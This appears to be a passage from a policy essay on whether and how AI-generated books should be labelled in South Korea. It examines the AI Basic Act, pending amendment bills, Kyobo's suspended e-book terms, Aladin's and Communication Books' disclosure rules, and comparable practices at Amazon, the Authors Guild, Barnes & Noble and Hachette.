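South Korea's AI Basic Act seems to be about products that run a model while the customer uses them, which would leave out finished books. The first duty in Article 31 is to warn people that the product *operates* on AI, and a finished book doesn't. However, the article covers operators that provide a product "using" generative AI, and in ordinary language a book written by ChatGPT is such a product. The ministry's guidelines support the narrower reading but don't settle the matter, because IAPP's *South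 Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that they are interpretive and not legally binding.

So the claim that the Act doesn't cover publishers is probably right for a firm that sells only finished books, but too broad for the book trade as a whole. A self-publishing service that gives customers an AI tool to write their books is offering an AI service and must label the files it produces. The same applies to a publisher whose e-book contains a chatbot that answers questions about the story. Luminary's engineers may well have built their own system for producing books, but if the company sells only the books, it isn't providing AI to anyone.

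Operators currently face little risk of punishment. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), and the government has suspended investigations and fines for at least the first year. The patent attorney Kwon Eun-gu (2026) wrote in a December column for iNews24 that the grace period leaves the labelling duty without force in practice. Many companies are also unsure what they have to do. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reported that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions about the Act by late September, 212 of them about transparency.

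### Bills that would change the duty

On 8 July 2026, Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 other lawmakers introduced a bill to relax the labelling duty. *"생성형AI 표시 의무 일부 완화"...김우영 의원, AI기본법 개정안 발의* (박, 2026) describes two exemptions. An operator would not have to label output if the AI only helped with standard editing, or if it did not substantially change the material the user supplied or its meaning. Kim's examples are mostly visual, such as correcting colours or generating a background. He argued that the law should stop people from hiding their use of AI without discouraging those who use it as an ordinary tool.

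The bill also replaces the Act's vague phrase about artistic and creative works with "cultural products", a term from another Korean law, and allows operators to label these products in the least intrusive way that works. Books would presumably qualify, because Korean law counts publishing as a cultural industry. However, the phrase it replaces is in the rule on realistic sound, images and video, so the change might affect an AI-generated cover photograph or the voice in an audiobook, and apparently not the text of a novel.

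Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party introduced another bill in late July. It would require developers to add machine-readable labels and companies that build services on their models to add visible ones. This would clear up some of the confusion among operators.

Neither bill, as described in the press, would extend the duty to publishers, and neither has become law, as far as is known. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on AI labelling exemptions* (2026) lists Kim's bill as under deliberation, and Ahn's proposed division of duties was still in committee in late September. They are among many bills to amend the Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine between 22 June and 3 August alone.

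The ministry has its own plan to revise the Act, prepared by a study group, and intends to hold a public hearing on it in December. The plan mainly concerns which companies the Act should cover, so it is the most likely way to bring in publishers or booksellers, although no report says that it mentions either. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Park Ji-yeon said that the Act does not clearly require social networks and streaming services to keep the labels on what they distribute. She recommended a separate law for them, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* (2026). Her reasoning could also apply to online bookshops.

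The obvious place for a separate rule on labelling books is the Publishing Industry Promotion Act. Newspim's *AI 표시의 법적 공백, 출판문화산업 진흥법이 메워야 한다* (2026), an opinion article from September, calls for that law to fill the legal gap on AI labelling. It notes that publishers now use AI for translation, proofreading, covers, illustrations and audiobooks as well as for writing. There is no known bill to amend the law in this way.

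Requiring publishers to label AI-written books is sensible in principle, because the publishing law already covers them and they are much better placed than OpenAI to know what ended up in a book. But the requirement would need a definition of "AI-written". One of Korea's largest booksellers tried to do without one, and it went badly.

### Kyobo's suspended terms

On 20 May 2026 Kyobo Book Centre notified its suppliers of new terms for e-books, audiobooks and other digital content. The terms were due to take effect on 22 June without publishers having to agree to them separately. Kyobo gave transparency about AI as its reason. One clause excluded all AI-generated books from its rental services for members and businesses, but not from sale.

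The terms did not define an AI-generated book, and the publishers objected that many ordinary e-books contain some AI work, from the cover to the copy-editing. Without a definition, a publisher could have lost its rental income from a carefully written history book because of an AI-generated illustration, or kept the income from a wholly generated book by interpreting the term narrowly.

The Korean Publishers Society had lawyers review the terms and found problems in about eight clauses. Only two concerned AI, namely the blanket exclusion and the lack of labelling standards. The rest covered general business matters, Bizhankook reported. For example, Kyobo wanted the right to suspend sales at its own discretion and to have all disputes heard in Seoul, which would have been expensive for small publishers elsewhere.

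Another clause made it harder for publishers to claim compensation when somebody distributes their books illegally. Instead of explaining their losses, as before, they would have to prove them objectively, although the evidence is usually in the bookseller's computer logs. When someone leaked 720,000 e-books from the online bookseller Aladin in 2023, the publishers got compensation only after considerable friction.

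The Society and the Korean Publishers Association wrote to Kyobo on 10 June asking it to stop, and Kyobo put the change on hold. After the two sides met on 25 June, Kyobo officially suspended the terms. It said it had not decided how to revise them and would consult publishers. There are no known reports of new terms since then.

The publishers said they agreed with the original aim, and an Association official said the two sides agreed that labelling needed to be addressed. If Kyobo had proposed only a short clause with a clear definition, publishers might have accepted it by the summer. Instead, Kyobo put its AI rule in the same document as changes to liability and jurisdiction, which gave publishers good reasons to reject the whole package.

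Kyobo also already had a label for books made with AI. The 교보eBook sales page for *AI-Generated News* (2025), an English-language e-book on journalism, describes it as a "book made using generative AI". The book is number 95 in a series called "The AI Revolution" and costs 11,000 won. A bookseller can therefore warn customers without a new law, but customers can't tell from this label whether a person wrote, checked or even read the book.

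### Aladin, Communication Books and the unfinished code

In 2025, Aladin began asking publishers to declare any use of AI, and it displays their answers on each book's product page. The system depends on publishers' honesty and on what their authors tell them. Choi Ah-young's experience with manuscripts shows that some editors discover the AI-generated parts only after signing a contract.

Communication Books, which publishes translated classics and nonfiction, tackles that earlier stage. It also publishes a series about AI, and readers had been asking whether AI had written it. The Korea Times reports that the company responded with these rules for authors:

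- They may not put AI-generated sentences directly into a manuscript, which the company treats as plagiarism.
- They are fully responsible for any errors that AI introduces.
- They may not credit AI as a co-author.
- If they used generative AI as a support tool, they must disclose this in a preface or note.

These rules are stricter than Aladin's request and more useful to editors, because they assign responsibility for mistakes. They help customers less, since a customer may see the preface only after buying the book. "Plagiarism" is an odd word for the offence because there may be no other author who was wronged, but using it presumably lets the company apply penalties that its authors already understand.

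The Korean Publishers Association has discussed a broader ethics code for AI, but had not finished it by February 2026. Its executive director, Park Yong-soo, worries that AI will damage readers' trust in books. A friend had sent him a photograph of an AI-produced book printed with obvious typos. He also said that publishers are keen to use AI to work more efficiently and have too many different opinions to agree easily. The Association has mixed interests too. Holloway reports in *Korean Publishers Embrace AI as ‘Reader’* that the Association's president, Kim Tae-heon, has described AI as a new kind of reader, which would make AI companies potential customers for licences.

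### Three books under the same rules

Consider three imaginary books. A publisher generates a stock market guide with a chatbot and sells it without reading it. A novelist has AI draft a novel and then rewrites it. A retired bus driver writes a memoir and uses AI to polish the sentences. Here is what each rule would mean for them:

| Rule | Stock market guide | Rewritten novel | Polished memoir |
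|---|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act | Publisher probably has no duty | Same | Same |
| Kyobo's existing label | Applies | Applies | Applies, if taken literally |
| Kyobo's suspended terms | No rental | Unclear | Unclear |
| Aladin's declaration | Required | Required | Required |
| Communication Books' rules | Forbidden | Forbidden if any AI sentences remain; otherwise disclose | Disclose; AI's own sentences forbidden |

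Every private rule would label or restrict the guide, while the law does neither. But the private rules are hard to enforce, because a publisher that invents a human author can also fail to declare its use of AI. Luminary is open about its methods, so it would lose less by declaring AI use than a firm that hides its methods would.

The novel is harder to label. If the novelist replaced every one of the AI's sentences, the AI was arguably a support tool under Communication Books' rules, and a note in the preface would be enough. If ten of the AI's sentences remain among 5,000, the novelist has broken the rules, and an editor would have almost no chance of finding them. Aladin avoids this problem by asking about "any" AI involvement, but that treats the novel exactly like the guide, which seems unfair to someone who may have spent a year on it.

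The memoir shows the problem with asking whether an author used any AI. If the bus driver's publisher is honest, Aladin's page will mention AI, as it would for the stock market guide. Readers tend to rate work lower when they believe a machine wrote it, so disclosing that AI corrected his grammar would put him at a disadvantage to an author who used AI and kept quiet. Communication Books' rules suit him better if the AI only points out mistakes. But if it suggests a smoother sentence and he pastes it in, he has inserted an AI-generated sentence, even though the memory it describes is his own.

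A publishing law could borrow the tests in Kim Woo-young's bill. The memoir would then be exempt if the AI only did standard editing or left the meaning substantially unchanged. The guide would need a label, and the novel probably would too, because the exemptions don't cover a person's changes to the AI's material. These answers are clearer than the present ones, but they still depend on facts that only the author may know, and even the author may not notice when a grammar correction changes the meaning.

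Whatever definition Korea chooses, buyers can't tell from an authorship label whether anyone has checked the facts. A declaration could also cover whether a named person has checked the text and takes responsibility for it. The novelist and the bus driver could say yes immediately. The publisher of the stock market guide could truthfully say yes only if it paid someone to read and check the book.

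### Amazon, the Authors Guild and Hachette

Amazon's 2023 disclosure rule for Kindle self-publishers made almost the same distinction as Kim's bill, separating AI-generated from AI-assisted content. Authors had to declare text that AI had created, even if they had edited it substantially afterwards, but not text they had written themselves and improved with AI. The guide and the novel would therefore need a declaration and the memoir would not. Because the rule depends on who wrote the first draft, a novelist who replaced 95% of an AI draft would have to declare it, while someone who used AI to polish all of their own prose would not.

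Amazon collected these declarations for its own use and did not show them to shoppers, so Aladin gave customers more information despite its weaker definition. Amazon's limit of three new titles a day restricts anyone who publishes in bulk, so it doesn't require a definition of AI.

The Authors Guild instead labels books written by people, with a voluntary "Human Authored" mark launched in January 2025. At launch, the Guild allowed minor help from AI, such as checking spelling and grammar. The bus driver could use the mark if he used AI only for such help, but the novelist could not. The Guild relies on the author's word, as Aladin does on the publisher's. Because the mark is voluntary, nobody has to admit to using AI, but readers can't tell from a missing mark whether AI wrote a book, since many human authors will never apply for one.

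Holloway reports that James Daunt, chief executive of the American bookshop chain Barnes & Noble, said the chain requires labels on AI-generated books, tries to exclude them from its website and never knowingly orders them for its shops. He added that he would stock them if there were clear demand. The current policy gives publishers little reason to label books truthfully, because a truthful label gets the book removed.

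In March 2026 Hachette, one of the largest American publishers, withdrew a horror novel before publication, after people online had accused the author of using AI to write parts of it. The author denied this and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book, according to Northeastern Global News' *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026). If the denial is true, somebody else ran the author's book through AI, and a declaration the author signed in good faith would have been wrong. If it is false, a declaration would have given Hachette a clearer case for breach of contract, but would not have proved who wrote the sentences.

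Another American author, Steven Rosenbaum, was open about using ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing after readers found invented or apparently invented quotations in his book about AI and truth. He accepted full responsibility and promised to correct later editions. Communication Books' rules would have required him to disclose his use of AI and accept responsibility, but someone would still have had to check the quotations before printing.
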